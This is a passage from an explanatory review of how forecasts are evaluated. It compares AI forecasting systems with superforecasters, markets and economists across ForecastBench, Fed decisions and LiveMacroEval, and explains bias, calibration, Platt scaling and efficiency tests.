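| Cassi AI | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| xAI, first submission | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| xAI, second submission | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 | 1.1 |

None of these results is close to statistical significance at the usual 5% level. That alone does not show equality, and the announcement gave no equivalence margin. Google DeepMind's result is compatible with no gap, but also with a true gap of two and a half standard errors. Cassi AI's result is the best evidence for parity because its estimated gap is so small. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

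AI systems performed differently on the benchmark's two types of question. By May they had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions, which the benchmark generates from regularly updated statistics. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for these questions alone. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill, since many require judgment about unusual events. In April the best AI system scored 75.8 on market questions, against 80.3 for the superforecasters. In July Cassi AI's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters.

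The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later. The institute adjusts for difficulty, using the market price for market questions. In Dominus's figures from August, the superforecasters beat that price by 0.0173 in Brier score, and Cassi AI's system beat it by 0.0220. That makes Cassi AI's system better by 0.0047, but only if market prices were equally hard to beat in both periods. A given lead would take more skill now if more traders, or better ones, had joined these markets since 2024, and less skill if the newer markets attracted less trading.

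Timing could also account for the difference. People get up to ten days to answer the benchmark's questions, while an automated system can answer at the last moment. Ten days of news improved the accuracy of the market price by 0.0076, which is more than Cassi AI's lead over the superforecasters. But the superforecasters may have used only part of those ten days, and they could look up newer prices when they answered, so timing is only a possible explanation. A contest with the same questions and the same deadline would show whether it is the right one.

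Dataset questions have no market price, so comparing results from 2024 and 2026 requires forecasters or simple reference forecasts that cover more than one period. Developers keep retiring old models, which makes such comparisons harder. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time and warns that rankings may change as more questions resolve. According to Good Judgment, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one of them still did in April.

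### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the claim of parity compares AI systems that keep improving with two-year-old forecasts from people working under poor conditions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But some of its objections are strong, and the institute accepts the main one, that the human forecasts are old.

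Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters had many questions and little time, mostly worked alone and barely updated their forecasts. It says about eight people answered each question, whereas it typically assigns at least 16 to a client's question, gives them a chance to revise their forecasts and combines those forecasts using structured methods. It cites randomized trials from the Good Judgment Project, the research program the company grew out of, in which teams consistently beat individuals.

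The number of people probably matters less than the other conditions. Under the formula above, with a correlation of 0.5, going from eight people to 16 reduces the mean squared error by only about 6%. Discussion and updating could make a larger difference. A comparison that allows them is suited to deciding which service to buy, but the AI systems' developers could reasonably ask for the same freedom to revise.

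Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on a data series and so resemble dataset questions. In an earlier post, it pointed out that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can tune their systems to those sources, while the superforecasters were seeing such questions for the first time. Tuning doesn't reveal the outcomes, so a system that does well after tuning is still forecasting. But because of the tuning, its results may not carry over to questions about other subjects, which matters to a client with an unusual problem.

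Other forecasters share some of these concerns. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey in which some respondents said that the old human baseline and the many attempts allowed to AI developers could exaggerate AI's abilities. The best of several hundred entries will usually have benefited from luck as well as skill, while there was only one panel of superforecasters.

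Other parts of the argument are out of date. *Not So Fast* cites Metaculus's contests as evidence that professionals beat bots "by a large margin". That was true up to mid-2025, but there was no significant gap in either 2026 contest. The paper also says that nobody has explored whether the leading systems merely follow market prices. Dominus has since compared the systems' accuracy with the market's and found some evidence that Cassi AI's system adds information beyond the market price.

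The institute promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values. New human forecasts on the same questions as the AI systems would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024. They would address Good Judgment's other complaint only if the superforecasters could also discuss and revise their answers.

Without a direct contest, estimates rely on trends. Alexander extended the trend in general-purpose models' scores to July 2026 and added nine months of progress to account for the search and other tools in specialized systems. This put the best AI systems at about 31 on a scale where top professionals scored 36, with parity about six months away. The estimate depends heavily on the nine-month allowance, which was based on a figure about nine months old. Several people in the field told Alexander that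 it was too low.

The Metaculus Cup avoids this kind of extrapolation because people and bots can enter the same tournament. A system from the startup Mantic finished fourth in a Metaculus tournament, a record for a bot at the time. Fourth place shows that a bot can compete with strong human entrants, but a rank is hard to turn into a measure of skill because the human entrants differ from one tournament to the next. If forecasts count until a question closes, a bot also gains from revising all its forecasts every day, which few people have time to do.

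### Interest-rate decisions

The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, financial markets and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the newspaper backtested the AI on decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep out later information. The AI was about as accurate as the market, and the superforecasters did better than the market.

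The AI's written explanations suggest why it matched the market. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Its forecast a week before the September 2025 meeting started from two sets of market odds. The newspaper concluded that the AI lacked "the judgment to see where the market errs". Using market odds is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but it makes matching the market poor evidence that the AI can forecast interest rates independently.

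The superforecasters have a longer record on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that an earlier Financial Times article found them 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper as saying that they also did better in 2023. Unlike the AI in its backtest, the superforecasters made these forecasts before the decisions, so they could not have benefited from hindsight.

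The Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and most are largely expected. In September 2025, the superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut, the market gave a little over 90%, and the AI gave less than 90% at first, then raised its forecast. The Fed cut rates. If the market was at 92% and the AI at 88%, their Brier scores were 0.0064 and 0.0144, compared with zero for the superforecasters. Differences of this size may reflect better judgment, or just more confidence in a period when the most likely outcome kept happening.

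Suppose the market gives the most likely outcome 92% before every Fed meeting and is perfectly calibrated, so that outcome happens 92% of the time. A forecaster who knows nothing about the Fed could always give the market's favorite 100%. This forecaster would gain 0.0064 on the market with each correct forecast and lose 0.1536 with each surprise, as much as 24 correct forecasts gain. The strategy would lose to the market in the long run. But about 13 meetings took place from November 2024 to April 2026, and the chance of no surprise in 13 meetings is about 34%, so the strategy would have beaten the market over that period about a third of the time.

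Good Judgment also cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 as evidence of its superforecasters' discipline. Futures markets swung towards no further rate increases, but the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI that relies on market odds could not have resisted that swing. This is a fair criticism of the system that the newspaper tested, but another system could put less weight on prices or ignore them. Only a test would show whether that made it more accurate.

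### Economic indicators before their release

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* describes a larger economic test, LiveMacroEval, which covers sixteen US indicators, including growth, consumer prices, employment and home sales. AI agents searched the web and estimated each figure every hour until the government or another body published it. Economists call such an estimate a nowcast, because it concerns the current period or one that has just ended.

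The four agents were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of the open model Qwen3, with 235 billion and 80 billion parameters. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so both were more than a year old by late 2026. All four models have successors, and the results probably understate what current systems can do.

The main comparison was between a single model and a crowd: the Bloomberg consensus, which is the median forecast of about 50 to 80 professional forecasters for each release. The consensus also includes forecasts submitted as late as the last few hours before the release, and some of the forecasters may have paid data that the agents lack.

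The developers wanted mistakes on important indicators to count more, so they weighted them by their effect on share prices. If x is the published figure, c is the consensus and σ is the typical size of past surprises, the surprise is (x − c)/σ. Using releases from 2010 to October 2025, the developers estimated a coefficient b for each indicator, the average move in US share-price futures for a surprise of one unit. They measured this move from five minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it. An agent's nowcast x̂ then implies a predicted move:

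r̂ = b × (x̂ − c)/σ

Let r be the actual move. The consensus implies no surprise, so its predicted move is always zero. The score compares the two sums of squared errors:

C = Σr², M = Σ(r − r̂)², score = (C − M)/(C + M)

An agent that always repeats the consensus scores 0, and one that predicts every move exactly scores 1. For consumer prices, b is about −11 hundredths of a percentage point, so predicting inflation one unit above the consensus amounts to predicting that share prices will fall by 11 hundredths. Suppose an agent does this twice. If share prices fall by 15 hundredths after the first release, the squared error is 225 for the consensus, which implies no move, and 16 for the agent. If they rise by 5 hundredths after the second, the squared errors are 25 and 256. The totals are 250 for the consensus and 272 for the agent, so the agent scores −0.04 even though it correctly predicted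 the direction of the larger move.

The main results cover releases from December 2025 to early May 2026. The developers ran a smaller test from 9 July to 7 August 2026.

| Forecaster | December–May | July–August |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −0.118 |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | −0.028 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a financial plug-in | not tested | −0.055 |
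| Team of agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | +0.020 |
| Statistical model using only the indicator's past | −0.118 | −0.611 |
| Qwen3, 80 billion | −0.122 | not tested |

GPT-5's score of +0.004 means that its squared error was about 0.8% lower than the consensus's, which the developers call a tie. Matching the median of dozens of economists is a good result for a single model, because the median is usually more accurate than a typical member of the panel. But the tie depends on which forecasts are compared. When the developers calculated a score for each of GPT-5's last five nowcasts, instead of only the last, the average was −0.010. When they compared forecasts from the day before, the score was −0.017. In the summer test, GPT-5 scored well below the consensus.

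The published uncertainty interval also leaves out the main source of luck. It allows for errors in estimating b but treats the releases as fixed. There were at most about 80 releases, and a different five months could have produced quite different surprises.

Share prices also move for reasons other than the surprise. This noise enters both C and M and pulls every score towards zero, which makes a tie easier to achieve. For the summer test, the developers also calculated scores using the share-price move that the surprise implied, in place of the actual move. GPT-5 then scored −0.267 instead of −0.118, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.404 instead of −0.080.

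### Inflation and plain errors

The agents were weakest on inflation. Two inflation measures and retail sales account for 87% of the average agent's shortfall against the consensus in the main test. There was little room to improve on the consensus for consumer price inflation, since it was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual figure in four of the five months. When a jump in energy prices raised inflation to 3.3% in March 2026, GPT-5's final nowcast was exactly right, while the smaller Qwen3 model stayed at 2.7%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which uses daily oil prices to estimate inflation, beat all four agents in a simulated betting contest on this indicator.

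The paper also reports errors without share-price weights for releases covering February and March 2026. Each is the squared error relative to the indicator's typical size.

| Result against the consensus | Indicators |
|---|---|
| No agent clearly better | Growth, durable goods orders, consumer prices, the Fed's preferred price index, consumer spending, retail sales |
| Some agents level or better close to release | Industrial production, manufacturing survey, unemployment |
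| Agents generally better close to release | Producer prices, employment, services survey, the four housing indicators |

The consensus beat the agents on several of the best-known figures, but the agents often did better where the consensus was poor or did not change in the last few days. Two months of data is very little, and the rankings depend on the measure used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently good on housing when judged by plain errors, and the Qwen3 models were among the weakest. But the larger Qwen3 model came first on housing when judged by the share-price score, which covers five months.

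The developers argue against adding up the plain errors. On their relative scale, producer prices would account for 42% of the total and consumer prices for 0.1%, because the monthly change in producer prices is often close to zero and dividing by it inflates the error. This is a good reason not to rank the agents by the total, but a user interested in one indicator still needs the separate results.

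The betting contest provides much less evidence than it appears to. Every hour, each agent used its nowcast to place an imaginary one-dollar bet at the odds on the prediction market Polymarket. All four agents made money on growth, and three beat the Atlanta Fed's model. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets in one window, but one published growth figure decided them all. Both growth windows covered the same quarter, so the growth results reflect only one outcome.

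### Signs of copying, and a team of agents

The agents could search the web, so they might have found the consensus and copied it. The developers checked for this in three ways. The agents' final nowcasts before each release were typically 0.42 units from the consensus, on the scale of past surprises, and the gap did not close as the release approached. Changes in the nowcasts correlated little with changes in the consensus or the Fed's models (the median absolute correlation was 0.11). GPT-5's largest revisions did not cluster around the dates when the Fed's regional banks updated their estimates.

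These checks are good evidence against simple copying, but the agents weren't fully independent. Their instructions included looking for "expert consensus". The developers note that only subscribers receive Bloomberg's survey, but for their summer test they took the consensus from a public website, Investing.com, which GPT-5 sometimes cited as a source. An agent that simply repeated the consensus would have scored 0. Three of the four agents scored worse than that in the main test, so departing from the consensus made their forecasts less accurate on this measure.

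In the summer test, the developers tried a team of three agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent estimated each indicator, a second checked the estimate with its own searches, and a third reconciled their results. The team was the only AI entry to score above the consensus. The surprises it predicted averaged 0.26 units, compared with 0.97 for the single agent's predictions and 0.62 for the actual surprises. It also got the direction right more often, 54% of the time compared with 38%.

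The formula for the score shows why both changes helped. Let κ be the size of the predicted share-price moves relative to the actual ones, and let φ measure how well the two line up, from −1 to 1. Dividing M by C gives

M/C = 1 + κ² − 2κφ

An agent beats the consensus when its κ is less than 2φ. The team had a κ of 0.10 and a φ of 0.25, so it beat the consensus. The single agent had a κ of 0.34 and a φ of −0.08, so it did not. It could not have beaten the consensus by making its predictions more cautious, because they tended slightly in the wrong direction.

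The team's lead over the single agent could be luck on the main score, where the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.093 to 0.209. The difference was significant on the version of the score without share-price noise. The test lasted about a month and used one version of each design. The team took about 15 minutes per run and averaged 173 web searches per run in late August, so some of its advantage may come from doing more research rather than from having a second agent check the first.

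## Bias and calibration

Some forecast errors follow a pattern that users can correct. If an economist's inflation forecasts are always half a point too low, a client can add half a point to each. Tests of bias and calibration check for such patterns. A forecaster is unbiased if their errors average zero, and calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time.

### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

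Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz published the standard test in 1969. It fits a straight line to a forecaster's record:

outcome = a + b × forecast + error

If the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, a user can take the forecasts as they are, without adjusting them. Researchers test the two values jointly because the estimates depend on each other. When the estimated slope is too low, the intercept is usually too high, and in a short record each may look acceptable alone even when the pair does not.

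If the regression gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 for an economist's inflation forecasts, a forecast of 4% should be read as 0.5 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.9%, and a forecast of 0% as 0.5%. Only a forecast of 1.25% needs no correction. The forecasts are too extreme if the slope b is below 1 and too cautious if it is above 1.

The average error can miss this completely, as in these five forecasts of growth:

| Forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Error | Corrected forecast (%) |
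|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 3.2 |

The errors average zero, so the forecaster is unbiased on this record, but the regression gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. The mean squared error splits into three parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of the forecasts + variance of the remaining errors

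The mean squared error here is 0 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.08 = 0.40. Correcting the forecasts removes the middle term and lowers the error to 0.08. Five forecasts are far too few to show that the pattern would continue, so a client could not count on the same improvement next time.

The regression has to explain outcomes by forecasts, not forecasts by outcomes. A researcher who picks out the years of fastest growth will nearly always find that forecasters predicted too little, because those years include good luck that nobody could have foreseen. Even an ideal forecaster's predictions vary less than the outcomes do. A fair test is to pick out the years with high forecasts and check what happened in them.

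### Bias in the surveys

Early studies often found bias. In 1981 Stephen Figlewski and Paul Wachtel concluded that the inflation forecasts in the Livingston Survey fitted adaptive expectations better than rational ones. A forecaster with adaptive expectations moves each forecast by a fixed share of the last error. If that share is half and inflation rises by one point every year, the forecasts end up two points too low and stay there as long as inflation keeps rising. According to *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting*, Dietrich and Joines criticized the study in 1983, and Figlewski and Wachtel replied the same year. The period also made bias hard to test for, because inflation rose for much of the late 1960s and 1970s, and a single long surprise can look like a habit of forecasting too low.

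In 1990 Michael Keane and David Runkle raised broader problems with how forecasters had been tested. Earlier researchers had often measured errors against revised data that forecasters could not have seen. Many had also averaged the panel's answers, which can hide what individuals do, or had pooled individual forecasts as if their errors were independent. An oil shock, for example, affects everyone's forecast at once. If 40 people forecast inflation for 40 quarters, and any two people's errors in the same quarter have a correlation of 0.8, the 1,600 forecasts contain about as much information as 50 independent ones. A researcher who ignored this would find bias far too often. Keane and Runkle allowed for these problems when they tested individual members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The forecasters appeared rational, although the study could not prove it.

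Later work mostly found little bias in the consensus and more in individual forecasters. Swidler and Ketchler reported in 1990 that the Blue Chip consensus was unbiased. Batchelor and Dua agreed a year later but found that some individual forecasters were biased. In 2007 Batchelor found the same pattern in Consensus Forecasts. In 2009, however, Ager, Kappler and Osterloh found that the consensus was consistently biased for some countries.

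An unbiased consensus can contain biased members, because a forecaster who is always half a point too high cancels one who is always half a point too low. But testing members one at a time produces false alarms, and shared shocks can make many unbiased members fail together. A more informative test is whether the optimists in one decade are still optimists in the next. Batchelor's 2007 study reported persistent optimism and pessimism, which luck does not easily explain. It also found that this persistence did not fit existing theories of why forecasters might gain from bias.

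### Two defenses of a biased forecaster

A biased forecast may be the right one for its user. Coroneo points out that a policymaker may suffer more when inflation is above the projection than when it is below. Let u be the harm from each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, and o the harm from each point by which it falls short. The average harm is lowest if the forecaster reports the value that the outcome has a u/(u + o) probability of falling below.

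A company that sets its wage budget a year ahead might lose three times as much when inflation is a point above the forecast as when it is a point below. The best forecast for the company is then the rate that inflation has a 75% chance of staying below. If its economist's probabilities for inflation follow a bell curve centered on 2%, with a standard deviation of one point, that rate is about 2.7%. The errors will average about −0.7 points and the regression will reject a = 0, but removing this bias would cost the company money.

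Researchers can test this defense. If it holds, about 75% of outcomes should fall below the forecast in every period, whether the forecast is high or low. The gap should also widen with uncertainty, to about 1.3 points if the standard deviation doubles. A slope different from 1 is harder to excuse, unless uncertainty rises or falls with the forecast. Researchers should estimate the ratio of losses from over- and under-forecasting in one period and test it in the next, because they could excuse almost any constant bias by choosing the ratio after the fact.

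Surveys that also collect histograms allow another check, because if economists shade only their point forecasts, the means of their histograms should still be unbiased. Clements (2025) notes in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited* that earlier studies found the two kinds of answer were not always consistent. Shading could explain this, but so could respondents updating their point forecasts and forgetting the histograms.

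The other defense is that the forecaster allowed for a rare event that did not happen. An economist might think growth will be 2.5% in a normal year but that each year has a 5% chance of a crisis in which output falls by 5%. The mean forecast is then about 2.1%. If no crisis comes, the outcomes will average nearly 0.4 points above the forecasts and the economist will look too pessimistic. Even if the 5% chance is exactly right, the chance of 20 years without a crisis is 36%.

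A longer record is the best test of this claim, but covering more countries can also help. At a rate of 5% a year, 30 countries should produce about 30 crises over 20 years, though the countries are not independent because crises often spread across borders. A researcher can also check what the economist wrote down at the time. Someone who gave almost no probability to a slump cannot later explain the errors by the risk of one. The opposite problem occurs when a short sample contains a rare shock, as with the inflation misses of 2021 to 2023. The shock can make a reasonable forecaster look biased.

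### Calibration on yes-or-no questions

The same regression works when the forecast is a probability p and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. If a is 0 and b is 1, events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. As before, a forecaster with a slope below 1 is overconfident, and one with a slope above 1 hedges too much.

Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to 50 events, of which 10 happen, and 70% to another 50, of which 40 happen. The events happened 20% and 80% of the time, so the regression gives a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of −0.25. A straight line is only a rough guide, since this one would turn a forecast of 90% into 110%. Researchers therefore often sort forecasts into groups and compare each group's average probability with the share of events that happened. The groups need to be large, because with 50 independent questions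 at 70%, the observed share will often be 6 or 7 points off by chance. Measuring it to within 3 points either way takes about 900 questions.

Good calibration is not the same as skill. Li and colleagues use a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 to separate the two:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probabilities and the observed frequencies, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the overall rate. Uncertainty is the Brier score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall rate. For the forecaster above, reliability is 0.1² = 0.01, resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and uncertainty is 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

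Perfect calibration would improve the score only to 0.16. Someone who answered 50% to all 100 questions would also be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.25. Most of this forecaster's advantage comes from telling likely events from unlikely ones, and adjusting the probabilities afterward cannot supply that ability.

### Density forecasts and overprecision

A density forecast gives probabilities for the full range of possible values, and researchers can check them all at once with the probability integral transform. For each outcome, they look up the probability that the forecaster gave to that value or anything lower. Suppose an economist puts 10% on inflation below 1%, 60% on 1 to 2%, 25% on 2 to 3% and 5% on anything higher, and inflation turns out to be 2.4%. If the probability is spread evenly within each interval, the transform is 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.80.

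If the densities are calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts, because outcomes should fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution a tenth of the time. Too many values near 0 and 1 indicate that the densities are too narrow, too many in the middle that they are too wide, and a cluster at one end that they are biased. The forecasts don't have to be about the same quantity, so the method also suits the numeric questions that AI systems answer in FutureEval.

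Economists' density forecasts often look too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. In a 2024 study, Campbell and Moore examined 16,559 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that the panel was on average 53% confident but correct only 23% of the time. Even forecasters who were 100% confident were right only about two thirds of the time. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) gives the same averages and adds that there was little sign of optimism, meaning that the forecasters did not consistently choose intervals that were too favorable. More experienced forecasters were right more often, but they were also more confident, so they were no better calibrated.

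A gap of 30 percentage points is very large, but the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone on the panel was forecasting the same few quantities and could all be wrong at the same time. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), by the New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro, gives a more mixed picture of the same survey. He and two colleagues divided each squared error by the variance of the forecaster's own histogram, using surveys from 1982 to 2022. The ratio should average 1 if forecasters judge their own uncertainty correctly.

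For forecasts between one and two years ahead, the average ratio was between two and four. If the densities are bell-shaped, a stated 90% range contains the outcome only about 76% of the time at a ratio of two and about 59% at a ratio of four. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, so forecasters were more accurate than they believed. The estimates are imprecise. Overconfidence about growth was statistically significant only beyond six quarters, and for inflation the 90% intervals for the ratio included 1 at every horizon.

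The difference in horizon can't fully explain why the two studies disagree. At least half of the survey's histograms concern the current year, where Del Negro found no overconfidence. If those forecasts were right as often as the forecasters expected, and the forecasters were at least as confident about this year as about next year, the overall share correct would be above 26%, but it was 23%. The studies' different measures probably explain some of the disagreement. A forecaster who puts 60% on growth of 2 to 3% is counted as wrong under one measure if growth is 3.1%, but under the other, the squared error may be small compared with the variance of the whole histogram. Both studies find that economists are overconfident at long horizons, but the evidence on short horizons is unsettled.

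Members of the panel also disagree widely about how uncertain the future is. For next year's growth, some usually report standard deviations below one percentage point, and others often report more than two. Better information could justify the confident members' lower figures, but then their errors should be smaller too.

Forecasters are sometimes less overconfident. Moore and Swift (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied thousands of forecasters over three years and found average overconfidence of about 3 percentage points, and about 1 point among trained forecasters who worked in teams. These forecasters gave probabilities for stated events, while economists have to divide 100% among many intervals, so the format may explain part of the difference.

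In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and called the conceptual foundations of its fan charts "weak". He added that the charts conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly and attracted little public attention, and he recommended replacing them with alternative scenarios. Coroneo agrees that it is fair to ask how far the charts depend on judgment, but argues that scenarios should accompany density forecasts such as fan charts, not replace them, because somebody has to choose which risks the scenarios show. Density forecasts also make the Bank's record easier to check. Researchers can test fan charts with the probability integral transform, but no outcome can prove a scenario wrong if it was published without a probability.

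### Do AI forecasters hedge?

Alur and colleagues suspect that the hedging they found in language models comes from a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, because those ratings may reward caution. They found that changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

Their individual examples are not convincing. In one, OpenAI's o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month, and the index rose. But the model's reasoning included a historical base rate of about 61%, so 60% was sensible. In the other, o3 lowered its probability that a swimming record would stand from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Some allowance was reasonable because the period included the Paris Olympics.

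The better evidence of excessive caution is that moving all the system's probabilities away from 50% improved its Brier score in the backtest by 0.0064. Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20 to 40% and 60 to 80%. The superforecasters' median was also too cautious, though less so. Multiplying its log odds by 1.72 would have given it the best score on those questions, compared with 2.27 for the AI system. Averages of several forecasts tend to be too cautious because each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so some of the system's caution probably comes from averaging and not from the language model.

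The same correction made forecasts worse on other questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log odds of averaged AI forecasts by √3, the factor that Alur and colleagues used, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts also became less coherent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the squared error on that check rose by 61%. For example, if a system gives an event 70% and its opposite 40%, the correction changes these to 81% and 33%, so their sum rises from 110% to 114%.

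*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes *KalshiBench*, a test using questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved after the models' training data ended. Several leading models were clearly overconfident. Li and colleagues summarize the result as systematic overconfidence on 300 questions, with most of the models scoring worse than the base rate. Those models would often have scored better with less confident forecasts.

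By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports small calibration errors for many models on live questions, also from prediction markets. The models received recent market prices along with the news, so their calibration may have come from the traders. The 1,367 events also comprised 72,136 yes-or-no markets, about 53 per event. When only one of dozens of candidates can win, nearly every answer is no, and a model can look well calibrated by giving almost every candidate a low probability.

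Even a single system's calibration seems to depend on the kind of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. The answers to many of ForecastBench's dataset questions are close to certain once a system has found the latest figures, so habitually cautious probabilities hurt its score. On a contested political question, the same system may read too much into a few news articles. These differences between questions could plausibly explain the conflicting results, but the tests also used different models, prompts and search tools.

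When Metaculus recalibrated bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, their Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, two and a half times the gain that Alur and colleagues obtained, and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Luck is a very unlikely explanation for either improvement. The gain on yes-or-no questions shows that the bots were poorly calibrated, but we can't tell from that gain alone whether they had been too cautious or too bold.

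### Platt scaling and fair comparisons

All these adjustments use Platt scaling, which is the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression on log odds. Using log odds keeps every corrected probability between 0 and 100%. A slope above 1 corrects hedging, and a slope below 1 corrects overconfidence. The constant corrects probabilities that are too high or too low overall. With a slope of 1.7 and no constant, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%, because its log odds rise from 0.85 to 1.44.

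| Stated probability | After a slope of 1.7 | Brier score improves if such events happen more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 63% of the time |
| 70% | 81% | 75% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |
| 97% | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The last column gives the midpoint between the two probabilities, because whichever probability is closer to the true frequency has the better expected Brier score. The adjustment always moves a forecast away from 50%, so it worsens any forecast on the wrong side of 50%. The risk is greater under a logarithmic score. If an event given 97% doesn't happen, the loss is 3.5 without the adjustment and 5.9 with it. Some developers limit their bots' probabilities for this reason, including 38% of the winners surveyed after a Metaculus tournament in fall 2025.

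Developers have to fit the slope on earlier questions, because fitting it to the test questions would use their answers. Alur and colleagues tried several methods both ways. The middle column below shows the results when they fitted the correction for each question to all the other questions in the same test, and the last column shows the results when they used an older, separate set.

| Method | Gain in Brier score, same test | Gain, older questions |
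|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.0069 | 0.0036 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0043 | 0.0006 |

Platt scaling lost about half its gain when it was fitted to older questions. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve and so adapts more closely to the questions used to fit it, lost almost all of its gain. Leaving out one forecast at a time does not guard well enough against overfitting if the remaining forecasts are closely related to the one left out. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* acknowledges that its own calibration results may be too optimistic because forecasts of the same question made on other dates remained in the data used for fitting.

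The older questions also need to resemble the new ones. That paper therefore tries a version with a separate constant for each source of questions and a penalty that keeps the constants small. Separate constants help if a model's probabilities are too high for one source and too low for another. If they are too extreme for one source and too cautious for another, each source needs its own slope. A developer who changes the underlying model should check the slope again, because the new model's probabilities may be more or less extreme than the old one's.

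Correcting only the AI's forecasts makes a comparison with people unfair. In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported that their bot had beaten the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. Before Platt scaling, the bot had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. They did not correct the crowd's forecasts. The AIA Forecaster's small lead over the superforecasters also depended on Platt scaling, but Alur and colleagues recognized the problem and corrected the superforecasters' median as well. Their system remained ahead even when they used the slope that worked best for the superforecasters on those same questions.

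A fair contest would correct both sides' probabilities or neither, with each side's slope fitted to its own earlier forecasts. When a client is choosing between two services, a developer can reasonably argue that the correction is part of the AI system, just as experience is part of a human forecaster. But the client can easily apply the same formula to a human panel's forecasts, so the AI should have to beat the panel's corrected forecasts too.

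## Tests of whether forecasters use information rationally

A forecaster can be unbiased and well calibrated and still fail to use all the available information. Economists call a forecast efficient if no one could have predicted its error from what was known when it was made. Past inflation, interest rates, the news and the forecaster's own earlier forecasts should not help anyone guess whether the outcome will be above or below the forecast.

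Efficiency is different from accuracy. Suppose inflation next year will be 2%, plus an effect of energy prices with a standard deviation of 1 point, plus unpredictable noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Forecaster A studies energy prices but exaggerates their effect by 40%. Forecaster B has no energy data and always answers 2%. A's mean squared error is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 and B's is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. A is much more accurate but inefficient, because A's forecasts are predictably too high when energy prices are high. B is efficient, because 2% is the best forecast B can make without energy data. If B could have looked up energy prices for free, B would be inefficient too, so a test of efficiency has to state which information it covers.

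The usual test is a regression of forecast errors on something the forecaster could have known:

error = c + d × known variable

Both c and d should be zero. When the known variable is the forecast itself, this test is equivalent to the Mincer–Zarnowitz test for bias. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, ran it on the average inflation forecasts of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1969 to 2010. The forecasts passed the test for bias, but they were inefficient, because the previous quarter's inflation, interest rates, oil prices and unemployment each helped to predict their errors.

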